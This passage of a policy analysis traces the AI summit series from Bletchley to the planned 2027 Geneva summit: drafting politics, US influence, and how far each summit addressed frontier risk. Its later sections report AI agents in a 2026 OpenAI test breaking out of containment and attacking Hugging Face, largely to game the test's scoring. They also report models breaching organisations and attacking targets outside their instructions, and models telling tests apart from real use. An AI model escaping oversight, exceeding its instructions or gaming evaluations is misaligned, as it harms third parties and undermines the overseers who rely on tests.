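| United Kingdom | Refused | Endorsed |
| "Safe" and "safety" | 6 uses | None |
| Severe risks from frontier AI | Absent | Absent |
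| UN panel and dialogue on AI | Both named | Neither named |
| "Inclusive" | In the title and 4 times in the text | None |
| Environment | "Sustainable" in the title and among the priorities | Energy efficiency and demand for resources |
| Market concentration | Something to avoid | Absent |
| "Voluntary" | 1 use | 10 uses |

The New Delhi declaration dropped safety, but it also dropped the UN bodies and the language of inclusion to which the Americans had reportedly objected. The environment remained mainly as a question of energy, a subject on which Washington and New Delhi could agree. Because so much changed at once, comparing the two summits' texts doesn't show which change won the American endorsement. Severe risk from frontier AI can't explain it, because that was missing from both texts. The endorsement also counts against the idea that the administration refuses all multilateral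 documents, though CEPA says the breadth of support in New Delhi was "by design", because the declaration asked so little of anyone.

The American delegations also had different aims at the two summits. At the time of the Paris summit, the administration was three weeks old and defining itself against Biden and the European regulators. By the New Delhi summit, it had an export programme and wanted partners for it. China, whose companies offered the main alternative to American exports, was "all but absent" from New Delhi, according to Perrigo, because the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. These circumstances would have made the United States more likely to endorse the New Delhi text even if it had contained a few mild references to safety.

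### Who asked for words to go

The reports from Paris are the only evidence so far that American negotiators asked for particular words to be left out. They rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a draft marked with American comments. The public drafts never mentioned existential risk, so the Americans either asked for the term to be left out in the administration's first ten days or asked later, when the drafts already omitted it.

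There is less evidence about the New Delhi summit. Brookings, Perrigo and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy all describe the American position there, and none mentions a request to delete "safety" or "risk". But none of them covers the drafting, so this is weak evidence that the US made no such request.

Washington could also have influenced the text without asking for anything. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke moments before Vance and called for global efforts to "address risks and build trust", according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). Indian officials then saw the United States refuse to sign the statement. They knew from the press which phrases had reportedly caused offence, and from Vance's speech what he thought of safety. Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering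 asking for an end to the summits because the meetings produced so few results. A host that wanted its summit to succeed had good reason to leave out anything that might keep the United States from endorsing the text.

A host that dropped wording because it expected American objections would leave few records of doing so, and would be difficult to distinguish from a host that never wanted the wording. Dated comments from Washington on an Indian draft would settle the question. Without them, American pressure remains a plausible contributing cause of the silence in New Delhi, but only a weak explanation for the omission of frontier risk in Paris.

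### The accord and the dialogue of autumn 2026

By September 2026, Trump was discussing advanced AI with China and with the companies that build it. AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said the industry needed to pace its work. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

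Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The subject had returned under a more dramatic name, since governments at Bletchley had written of "frontier AI" and never of superintelligence.

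Trump's view of the pace of development did not change. He vowed that week never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press and CBS News reported. Earlier in the month he had dismissed the need for any guardrail except a strong president. These statements are compatible with the accord, because an external auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls without anyone having the power to stop its training. The accord is between a president and domestic companies, and the dialogue involves only two governments. Neither gives authority to the United Nations or the summit series, which is what Kratsios had ruled out.

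Since January 2025 the administration has consistently opposed rules that slow development, rules written by foreign or international bodies, and the use of "safety" to cover work on bias or climate. But it has accepted voluntary controls, tests for national-security risks and direct talks with Beijing. This is a narrow version of safety, and it relies heavily on the companies' good faith. After the New Delhi summit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that several companies that signed the Seoul commitments had yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised.

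The administration's position may also be less settled than this list suggests. Kratsios called the risks "speculative" in February 2026, and the accord came seven months later, after a series of incidents, so officials may have been reacting to events more than applying a doctrine. The 2027 Geneva summit could help clarify the position. If Washington objects mainly to international authority, it should be able to endorse a voluntary text that names severe risks from frontier AI and gives no role to the UN. Refusing such a text would mean that it objects to addressing those risks at all.

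## 2025 to February 2026: India's agenda and the part played by the host

In September 2025, five months before the New Delhi summit, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, said AI was probably the last chance for Global South countries, including India, to "grow rich and prosperous before they grow old", according to the Atlantic Council. Someone who believes this will worry more about missing out on AI than about the harm it might do.

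### What India wanted

Abhishek Singh runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, and was a lead organiser of the summit. He gave three goals for it in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026). The first was for governments to discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation. The second was for India to present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world". The third was to give poorer countries easier access to computing power, data and algorithms. Transformer found it telling that he listed access last, since the organisers presented the summit as the voice of the developing world.

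India wanted to produce AI as well as use it. The country generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of global data-centre capacity, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The government had provided more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run models, and aimed for 100,000 by the end of 2026. Its 2026–27 budget gave a long tax holiday to cloud companies that use Indian data centres. Indian developers launched their own models at the summit. Prime Minister Narendra Modi set out a vision of sovereignty in which "Data belongs to those who generate it", the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reported.

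The government also wanted AI in public services. Technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said Modi's aim was to deploy the technology "at scale", and the organisers highlighted uses in farming, health care, education and government. India has an interest in these uses because it has many languages and overstretched services. Other poor countries have similar problems.

India also had a diplomatic motive. CPPR (2026), an Indian think tank, argues that India wanted to shape global norms because it believed they would otherwise be set by a few American companies or by European rules designed for European markets. In CPPR's view, India placed itself between the American and European approaches but closer to the American one, because it stressed opportunity and did not promote binding rules. This describes the summit fairly, but India did adopt binding rules at home. On 10 February, six days before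 the summit opened, the government announced deepfake rules that require platforms to take material down within three hours. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, ranks them among the strictest in the world.

### From aims to sutras and chakras

The organisers arranged these aims under Sanskrit names. The "mantra" was "impact". Below it were three sutras, or themes, called People, Planet and Progress, and seven chakras, or pillars, each with its own working group.

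The word "impact" draws attention to results that a government can count, such as patients diagnosed or pupils taught. For Carnegie India's researchers, the questions were how people actually use AI and to what effect. A successful safety test does badly by this measure, because nothing visible happens when a company fixes or withholds a dangerous model. Harm is also an impact, and the organisers did ask about effects on jobs, but most of the working groups looked for benefits to spread.

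| Working group | Heading in the declaration | Main separate result | Reported endorsers of that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Human Capital | Guiding principles on reskilling | 24 countries |
| Inclusion | Access for Social Empowerment | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | 20 countries and UNICEF |
| Safe and trusted AI | Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons | 22 countries and UNICEF |
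| Resilience | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI | Not reported |
| Science | Science | Network of AI for Science Institutions | Not reported |
| Democratising AI resources | Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 22 countries, or 25 countries and organisations |
| Economic growth and social good | Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons | Not reported |

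The figures come from CPPR and, for the higher count of the charter's endorsers, from Singh and colleagues. Each government could choose which of these results to support. CPPR thinks this opt-in design let nearly 100 countries take part without agreeing on one binding text. It also meant that about ninety governments and organisations endorsed a declaration that mostly "takes note" of initiatives, while only about a quarter of them signed up to any one initiative whose count is known.

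The Global AI Impact Commons is the result closest to the idea of impact. It is an online collection of AI projects that have already helped people, each described in the same format with its outcomes, partners, costs and staffing. One entry covers Adalat AI, software used in Indian courtrooms. African courts are now piloting it because they share India's common-law tradition and the software needs few resources. The Carnegie India researchers want the collection to include failures too, because without them officials could see what worked in one place but not how often similar projects fail.

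Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises international dialogue, told Transformer that a good consultant would have advised India to push one thing, "maybe two". Singh bristled at the criticism and called the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive".

### Company pledges and the investment total

Thirteen AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, to inform policy on jobs and skills. They also promised to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

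Before the summit, Singh had hoped that companies would share usage data with governments, as Anthropic was already doing by publishing its own, so that governments could plan training for workers. He called this a "work in progress". The companies agreed to publish the data in aggregate, so at least one signatory was promising something it already did. The promise on languages may do more for safety than its wording suggests. DGA Group reads it as extending safety testing to other languages, which matters because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but grant it in another language. However, neither commitment limits what a model may be able to do, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls them "fairly mild from a frontier AI perspective".

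Reports of the investment pledges differ. According to Fortune, Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reports more than $250 billion for infrastructure and another $20 billion in venture funding, while CPPR reports $250 billion in total.

The largest pledges are hard to reconcile with these totals. Reliance Industries promised $110 billion and the Adani Group $100 billion, which together exceed the minister's figure. But Reliance plans to spend over seven years and Adani by 2035. If both spend at an even pace, only about $50 billion falls within Vaishnaw's two years, and other investors would have to supply the remaining $150 billion. Microsoft had already committed its $17.5 billion for India the previous year, and it is unclear whether officials counted it.

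India's official Economic Survey for 2026 had warned that data centres could put severe stress on the country's electricity grids and groundwater. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that their water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, much of it in cities already short of water. The strain on energy and natural resources that the declaration mentions was therefore also a domestic concern for India.

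### The drafting of the declaration

European Union documents again give the best dates. On 15 January 2026 the Council secretariat issued *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (Council of the EU, 2026), a note about a text for New Delhi, for a meeting of national officials a week later. The summit was then five weeks away, whereas for Paris the Commission had given nearly twelve weeks' notice and officials had seen at least three drafts. European governments that wanted a stronger passage on risk had little time to ask for one, though no document shows that any of them tried.

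The text of the summit declaration was almost finished by 10 February. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a restricted paper of that date, differs from the version that India's Ministry of External Affairs later published only in details such as spelling ("complimentarily" became "complementarity"), a comma and a blank left for the number of countries. Neither version contains the words "safety" or "risk". On 13 February the Council circulated the same text, with the same mistakes, for endorsement.

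So nothing said in New Delhi can have removed those words. The text had settled ten days before Kratsios gave his speech against global governance. India delayed the release to "maximise" the number of signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. More signatories joined during the delay and the text stayed the same, so the late publication doesn't point to a last-minute dispute over wording.

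The cover note calls the 10 February text "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but no one has published it. If an earlier version becomes available and contains "safety" or "risk", those words were removed during negotiation, and comparing the two versions might show when.

### The AI Safety Commons

DGA Group says that the working group's proposed "AI Safety Commons", part of India's plans, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. It also says that provisions of the declaration "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but gives no source for either claim and doesn't say who applied the pressure.

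The old name was still in use on 11 December 2025, when the working group met at the engineering university IIT Madras. The programme, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) from CeRAI, the university's centre for responsible AI, lists a keynote, a panel and a closed roundtable on an "AI Safety Commons". The working group's chair, Balaraman Ravindran, gave the opening remarks. A separate announcement from IIT Madras (2025) uses the same name. By 10 February the Council's copy had "Trusted AI Commons", so the organisers changed the name between those dates.

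The contents changed much less than the name. In December the group wanted a shared collection of datasets, benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols. The declaration lists "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices", with a separate guidance note. CPPR still describes the finished framework as a repository of "technical AI safety resources", including methods for attacking a system to find its flaws and for reducing bias. India would host a small secretariat, and a steering group would meet twice a year. The collection was not yet open to the public when DGA Group wrote about it in late February.

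The declaration changed or dropped other terms besides the Commons. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but its section has the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The group on inclusion became "Access for Social Empowerment", and "inclusivity", a theme of Modi's own speech, appears nowhere in the text. The language of safety and inclusion disappeared only from the declaration, which every government had to accept, and survived in documents that governments could decline to sign. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of results, includes the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI and a document on child safety.

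India's preferences don't easily explain this pattern, because India had chosen both words. The pattern fits the preferences of the Trump administration, which had reportedly objected to "inclusive" in Paris and attacked the emphasis on safety there. The European Union is a less likely source of the change. DGA Group reports that it withheld support from some of the results because they duplicated work at the United Nations, and it had endorsed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI a year earlier. The United States did not join the 22 countries that endorsed the Commons, even under its new name.

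Nobody has said on the record who asked for the change. The most useful clue is in the Carnegie India essays, where Tejas Bharadwaj writes that India stayed committed to discussing safety "despite not pushing for its inclusion in the summit declaration". If that is right, India proposed the word and then dropped it. The Americans may have asked it to, or Indian officials may have expected them to object and avoided the argument. That week India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supplies, and issued a joint declaration with the United States favouring an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly" to innovation.

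The word "safety" and the subject of severe risk are probably missing for different reasons. The December programme uses "safety" mostly for reliability, fairness and access to testing tools in poorer countries. The organisers had provisionally listed panellists from Britain's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, which both work on frontier safety, but the programme has no session on weapons or loss of control. Abhishek Singh told Transformer that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table". He added that "the worst has not come true" in two years and that the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park". No document from the Indian side suggests that a passage on severe risk was ever planned.

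Nidhi Singh rejects the idea that India left frontier risks behind. In her introduction to an interview with Ravindran, she pointed to the Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note on governance as two of the summit's most significant results. Both contribute to safety in the broad sense. For example, a ministry in Nigeria that is buying an AI system could use shared tests to check it for bias. They are weaker evidence that India was still addressing frontier risks. Her colleague Bharadwaj wrote that before the summit India had "moved beyond the discourse on frontier AI, its safety, and risks".

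### Four hosts and their summits

According to the host explanation, each government put its own interests on the programme. The four hosts' domestic policies can be compared with what they did with their summits.

| Host | AI policy at home | What the summit brought in | Pledges around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Light regulation; £100 million for "sovereign capabilities" and adoption | Frontier risk | A safety institute; voluntary state testing of new models |
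| South Korea, 2024 | A Digital Bill of Rights; the aim of becoming the third AI power; low-power chips | Innovation and inclusivity | Sixteen companies' safety commitments; cooperation between institutes |
| France, 2025 | Spreading AI through the economy; catching up with American companies | Public-interest AI; more on work and energy | €109 billion; a public-interest platform |
| India, 2026 | Shared computing power; Indian models; AI in public services | Access, adoption and skills | Thirteen companies' commitments on usage and languages; $200 billion or more |

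For three of the four hosts, the summit closely matched the host's interests, even in details such as the mention of Korea's low-power chips in a ministerial statement. But every government has several interests, and someone who knows how a summit turned out can always pick the one that fits. A fairer test asks what kind of summit people would have expected based only on what the host government had said or started before Bletchley or soon after it.

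Korea and France pass the test, because Korea's Digital Bill of Rights and France's strategy for spreading AI both predate Bletchley. India passes only in part, because the declaration from the ministers' meeting it hosted in December 2023 already leaned towards innovation but still included a call for "safe" AI. The declaration therefore predicts the emphasis on development but not the absence of the word "safe".

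Britain's summit does not fit the theory that a host's interests explain its summit's agenda. British AI policy was about growth until the spring of 2023, and anyone predicting a summit from that policy would have expected one more like Paris. Sunak did want influence for Britain, but if any wish for influence counts as a host interest, the theory fits all four summits and could not have predicted how they would differ.

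Attention to safety also did not decline at every summit, although the change of host is often used to explain such a decline. Seoul went further on severe risk than Bletchley. If the host determined the agenda, attention to safety would rise or fall depending on who was in charge. That does not by itself explain why frontier risk disappeared in 2025 and remained absent in 2026.

One possible reason for the shift is the kind of government that volunteers to host. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have never hosted a summit. A host without such companies has an obvious interest in access and investment, but its interest in limits is harder to predict. Limits on frontier models would do it little harm, and it would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else. Hosts seem to favour access and investment over limits because they now use the summits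 to attract the companies they might want to restrain. In New Delhi, OpenAI became the first customer of an Indian company's new data-centre business, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru. Some policymakers told Fortune that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

That is a plausible account of Paris and New Delhi, but a host that wants investment can still focus on safety. Sunak also courted investors in 2023, and Korea had a commercial interest in selling chips.

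### What passed from one host to the next

Since the series has no secretariat, a subject stays on the agenda only if the next host wants it or someone from the previous summit stays to press for it. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where the work on severe risk grew. India co-chaired the Paris summit, where access for poorer countries was a large part of the programme. That became the main subject of the next summit, which India hosted. Britain had no comparable role in Paris, where the promise on thresholds lapsed. Three cases are few, but they suggest that a co-chair can keep its own subject on the agenda for another year.

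In New Delhi, Brazil and Japan co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI. Japan had its own safety institute and had endorsed the summit texts on frontier risk. Its co-chair, Yoichi Iida, was due to give a keynote at the December meeting. Japan had the position and background to raise severe risk, but the group said nothing about it publicly. As co-chair of one of seven working groups, Japan had much less influence than a co-host would have had.

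There was less continuity in the summits' texts than in the people involved. The Paris statement had mentioned Bletchley and Seoul, but the New Delhi declaration mentions no earlier summit. It also leaves out the energy and employment observatories that governments had welcomed in Paris a year earlier, and the public-interest platform, although India was one of its founders.

The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes could continue even if the summit host ignored them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that experts increasingly thought the network of institutes might set global standards for AI safety.

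The companies' safety promises were more vulnerable, because a summit was the obvious place to ask whether the companies had kept them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments on severe risk and later the New Delhi commitments. The later commitments did not cancel the earlier ones, but the host gave the companies no public occasion to report on what they had promised in Seoul.

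## 2025 to 2026: evidence of frontier risk grows while the summits say less

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments had little direct evidence that a frontier model could cause severe harm. They had warnings from developers and scientists, early tests of GPT-4, and forecasts about later models. By the time of the New Delhi summit, developers had classified some of their own models as potentially dangerous, and one had reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. Governments also had two full editions of the scientific review that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley, but the declaration they endorsed in New Delhi did not include the word "risk".

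### The evidence at each summit

| Date | Evidence | Summits and hosts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Warnings and forecasts | Bletchley: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| January 2024 | RAND finds that AI gave no significant help in planning a biological attack | |
| May 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report | Seoul: ministers describe help with weapons and evasion of oversight |
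| January 2025 | First full edition of the report | |
| February 2025 | | Paris: nothing on severe risk |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's first "High" rating in biology | |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports an espionage campaign run largely by AI | |
| 3–5 February 2026 | Second edition of the report; OpenAI's first "High" rating in cyber | |
| 18–19 February 2026 | | New Delhi: nothing on severe risk |
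| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test | Switzerland announces two priorities for Geneva |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's first "Critical" rating, in cyber | The Swiss minister in charge asks for minimal rules |

Governments described severe risk in most detail at Seoul, when the measured evidence for it was weakest, so weaker evidence can't explain why later summits said less. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a RAND study published four months before Seoul, compared attack plans from teams using a language model and the internet with plans from teams using the internet alone. Experts saw no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Ministers at Seoul were thinking about future models, which was reasonable.

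OpenAI reserves its "High" rating in biology for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, which is close to the danger ministers had named at Seoul. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company said it had no definitive evidence that its new product could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. On 5 February 2026, eleven days before the New Delhi summit opened, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) applied the High rating in cybersecurity for the same reason. A company may gain from describing its product as powerful, although the rating obliges it to pay for extra safeguards.

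In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions. The hackers got into only a small number of the targets, and the model sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Anthropic was the only source for most of this, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little for them to check its claims.

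### Two editions of the scientific report

Yoshua Bengio's team published the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report twelve days before the Paris summit and the second fifteen days before leaders met in New Delhi. Both editions cover many harms, from deepfakes to job losses, but the comparison below covers only the dangers that governments named at Bletchley and Seoul and the tests meant to detect them.

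| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | A model sometimes wrote better plans than experts with internet access; one developer raised its own risk rating from low to medium | Several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices |
| Cyberattacks | Models could find and exploit some weaknesses on their own | An AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software in one competition; criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI |
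| Loss of control | Broad agreement that current models lacked the necessary abilities; wide disagreement about the next several years | Early signs of some of those abilities, but not enough to cause loss of control |
| Testing | Tests often missed dangers | Models more often told a test apart from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities |

The finding on cyberattacks changed most, from what models could do in experiments to what attackers were doing with them. The finding on biology changed less than it seems to, because "could not rule out" describes the limits of a test as much as the ability of a model. The second edition was still fairly reassuring about loss of control of existing systems. Abhishek Singh, who helped to organise the New Delhi summit, had said "the worst has not come true", and the second edition did not contradict him.

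The finding on testing affected governments more directly, because their safety institutes depend on tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and still be dangerous. Governments could have responded by agreeing on better shared testing methods, which the leaders at Seoul had asked for.

The New Delhi declaration was nearly final on 10 February, a week after the second edition came out. Few delegations could have read the report, proposed a sentence for the declaration and got it agreed in that time. But Bengio's team had published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, so the main points were not new. The French had even more notice of the first full edition, because they had known since the Seoul summit when to expect it.

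### A trial in which AI made little difference

The best experiment on biological risk came out the same month as the New Delhi summit and gave sceptics their strongest data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, the other only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who had used AI.

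Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In some earlier tests, AI had appeared to make planning an attack on paper easier, but this trial tested whether people could do the physical work, where a chatbot's advice is only part of what they need.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled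 them.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists over a summer. It doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help, or what a novice could do with a model released a year later. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. The trial also has no bearing on cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory and which an AI agent can carry out itself.

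A sceptical delegate in New Delhi could therefore have cited the trial to defend leaving biological weapons out of the declaration, though the drafters don't seem to have had it in mind. The governments at Bletchley were also uncertain, but they still wrote about the "potential" for catastrophic harm. The New Delhi signatories had more evidence and could have used the same word.

### After New Delhi

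Most of the new evidence in 2026 concerned cyberattacks. In May Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that progress on cyber tasks was ahead of the earlier trend. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test would score them.

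Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the first of them in April. On 1 September OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" in cyber, the highest level in its framework. The first "High" rating had come seven months earlier. OpenAI released the model that month with the most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. Later in September, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the British institute reported tests of an early version with those safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

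The July attack came closer than any earlier incident to the evasion of human oversight that ministers had described at Seoul, because agents left the environment meant to hold them. The damage was limited, however, and METR's finding about motive suggests that the agents were badly controlled and trying to win a test, more than that they were hostile to people. The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, speaking in Dublin, called such incidents "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet". He expected they could be major within the next couple of years without more work on security.

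Governments noticed. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly that September, compared with about 50 the year before (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). The UN and Barbados called a special meeting on AI safety because of the incidents. The AI summit series had its next chance to respond in Geneva, where the host was still setting the agenda.

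### Whether Geneva responded

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, expressed interest in hosting a summit as early as Bletchley, according to his department. At the Paris summit in February 2025 he proposed holding one in Geneva. He thought it "would be a good thing to position Switzerland with its universities and companies", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*.

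Internal papers give a clearer view of what his government wanted. They became public in 2026 as UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), named after Rösti's department and the foreign ministry. The first paper, from June 2025, lists five aims for the summit:

- showing the strength of Swiss AI
- acting as a bridge between rival powers
- protecting Geneva's place in world diplomacy
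- putting AI at the service of international law
- encouraging Swiss firms to use the technology

None of the aims concerns frontier safety. The ministries wanted governance that "appropriately" controls AI's risks, but the harms they describe are discrimination, opaque decisions and misuse of personal data. They wrote that Rishi Sunak had wanted to use Bletchley to draw attention to safety risks, which were in the foreground "at that time".

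In the second paper, from December 2025, the ministries declined to set any themes. They argued that AI was moving so fast that topics chosen then would probably be out of date within months, and they also wanted to see the results from New Delhi first. More than 80 suggestions had already come in from federal offices and outside groups. Waiting was a sensible way to let the evidence shape the agenda, and no earlier host is known to have planned so deliberately for its themes becoming outdated.

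In New Delhi in February 2026, President Guy Parmelin formally announced the Geneva summit and called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", Swissinfo reported. Bernard Maissen, who runs the Federal Office of Communications, told NDTV that Switzerland could host a conversation balancing "innovation and safeguards". He acknowledged concerns about safety in general, misinformation, and the effect of technology on young people. NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India* said the New Delhi declaration strongly emphasised safety, although the declaration does not contain the word.

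In early July, days before the attack on Hugging Face, Rösti announced the dates and the two priorities. He said Geneva would build on the momentum of New Delhi, according to NDTV (2026), and that responsible innovation and progress reinforce each other. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, where he spoke for about forty countries that campaign for freedom online, he also named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*. All three are serious, but none depends on the abilities of frontier models.

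The Swiss Federal Council formally set out its direction for the summit on 12 August, after Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic had all disclosed what had happened in July or earlier. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), it added a theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme. It kept the two priorities, prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI".

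The word "safe", absent from the New Delhi text, had returned. But the phrase concerns the use of AI, and the July attack happened while a developer was testing its models, before any customer had used them. This reading may put too much weight on the English word "use", because Swiss reports in German and French also mention trustworthy development. The official summit page, BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), also describes the framework as open enough to take in new developments.

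Asked a month later, on 15 September, whether the government was underestimating the danger, Rösti answered that he did not want to choke off innovation, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). He thought too many rules could keep companies out of Switzerland, and that Swiss direct democracy could absorb risks without them. A referendum can do little, however, about a model that an American company is testing on its own servers. He also welcomed large American developers' decision to slow down. At the same event he said the summit's main aims were to promote Switzerland to AI companies and, after that, to advance international cooperation, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*.

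Members of parliament and campaigners pressed for a change of course. In September Daniel Stauffacher of ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, argued in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that "Switzerland's Hour Has Come" on extreme risks. He opened another article, in Le Temps, with the attack on Hugging Face. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* lists both articles. In early October, members of the lower house called for the summit to put risks at its centre and to produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

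Members of parliament then put two different demands to the government. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues wanted it to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from the most capable models. The government opposed this on 13 November, though it partly shared her concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The cross-party group asked for less. It wanted Switzerland to work at Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on the models' capabilities and effects, and it wanted support for an international network to share standards and provide independent testing. Six days after opposing the treaty, the government said it was ready to accept these motions, as reported in cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit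 an*. It gave no reasons, and the lower house had yet to vote on the motions.

The second demand is close to what ministers promised at Seoul. If parliament adopts it and the government acts on it, Switzerland will be the first host since South Korea with a brief to seek agreement on severe risks. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the cross-party group, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had acquired an "appetite" after initial hesitation and now sounded more ambitious at events, though he has an interest in claiming success. Early preparations suggest less change. On 2 December the Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026) reported on an official pre-summit event in Bengaluru, where Indian and Swiss participants discussed data governance, sustainable data centres and access to computing power, topics that would also have suited the New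 Delhi summit.

The response was partial, came through parliament, and took four months from the July attack. The official priorities did not change, and a programme or draft declaration would be better evidence of a change than a willingness to accept a motion. Rösti wants the summit to produce a joint declaration that governments would develop further in the United Arab Emirates in 2028. That would give governments an occasion to follow up on a promise made in Geneva, which the Seoul promise on thresholds lacked.

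### Why the evidence did not set the agenda

Long planning explains some of the gap. The French had started their working groups eight months before the Paris summit, and India's text was almost finished five days after OpenAI's cyber rating. Switzerland is a useful check on this explanation because it kept its themes open. It still chose priorities that fitted the aims of June 2025, and kept them after the July attack. The Swiss had decided early why they wanted a summit, and a government that wants to show off its laboratories and attract companies will tend to choose themes that help it do so.

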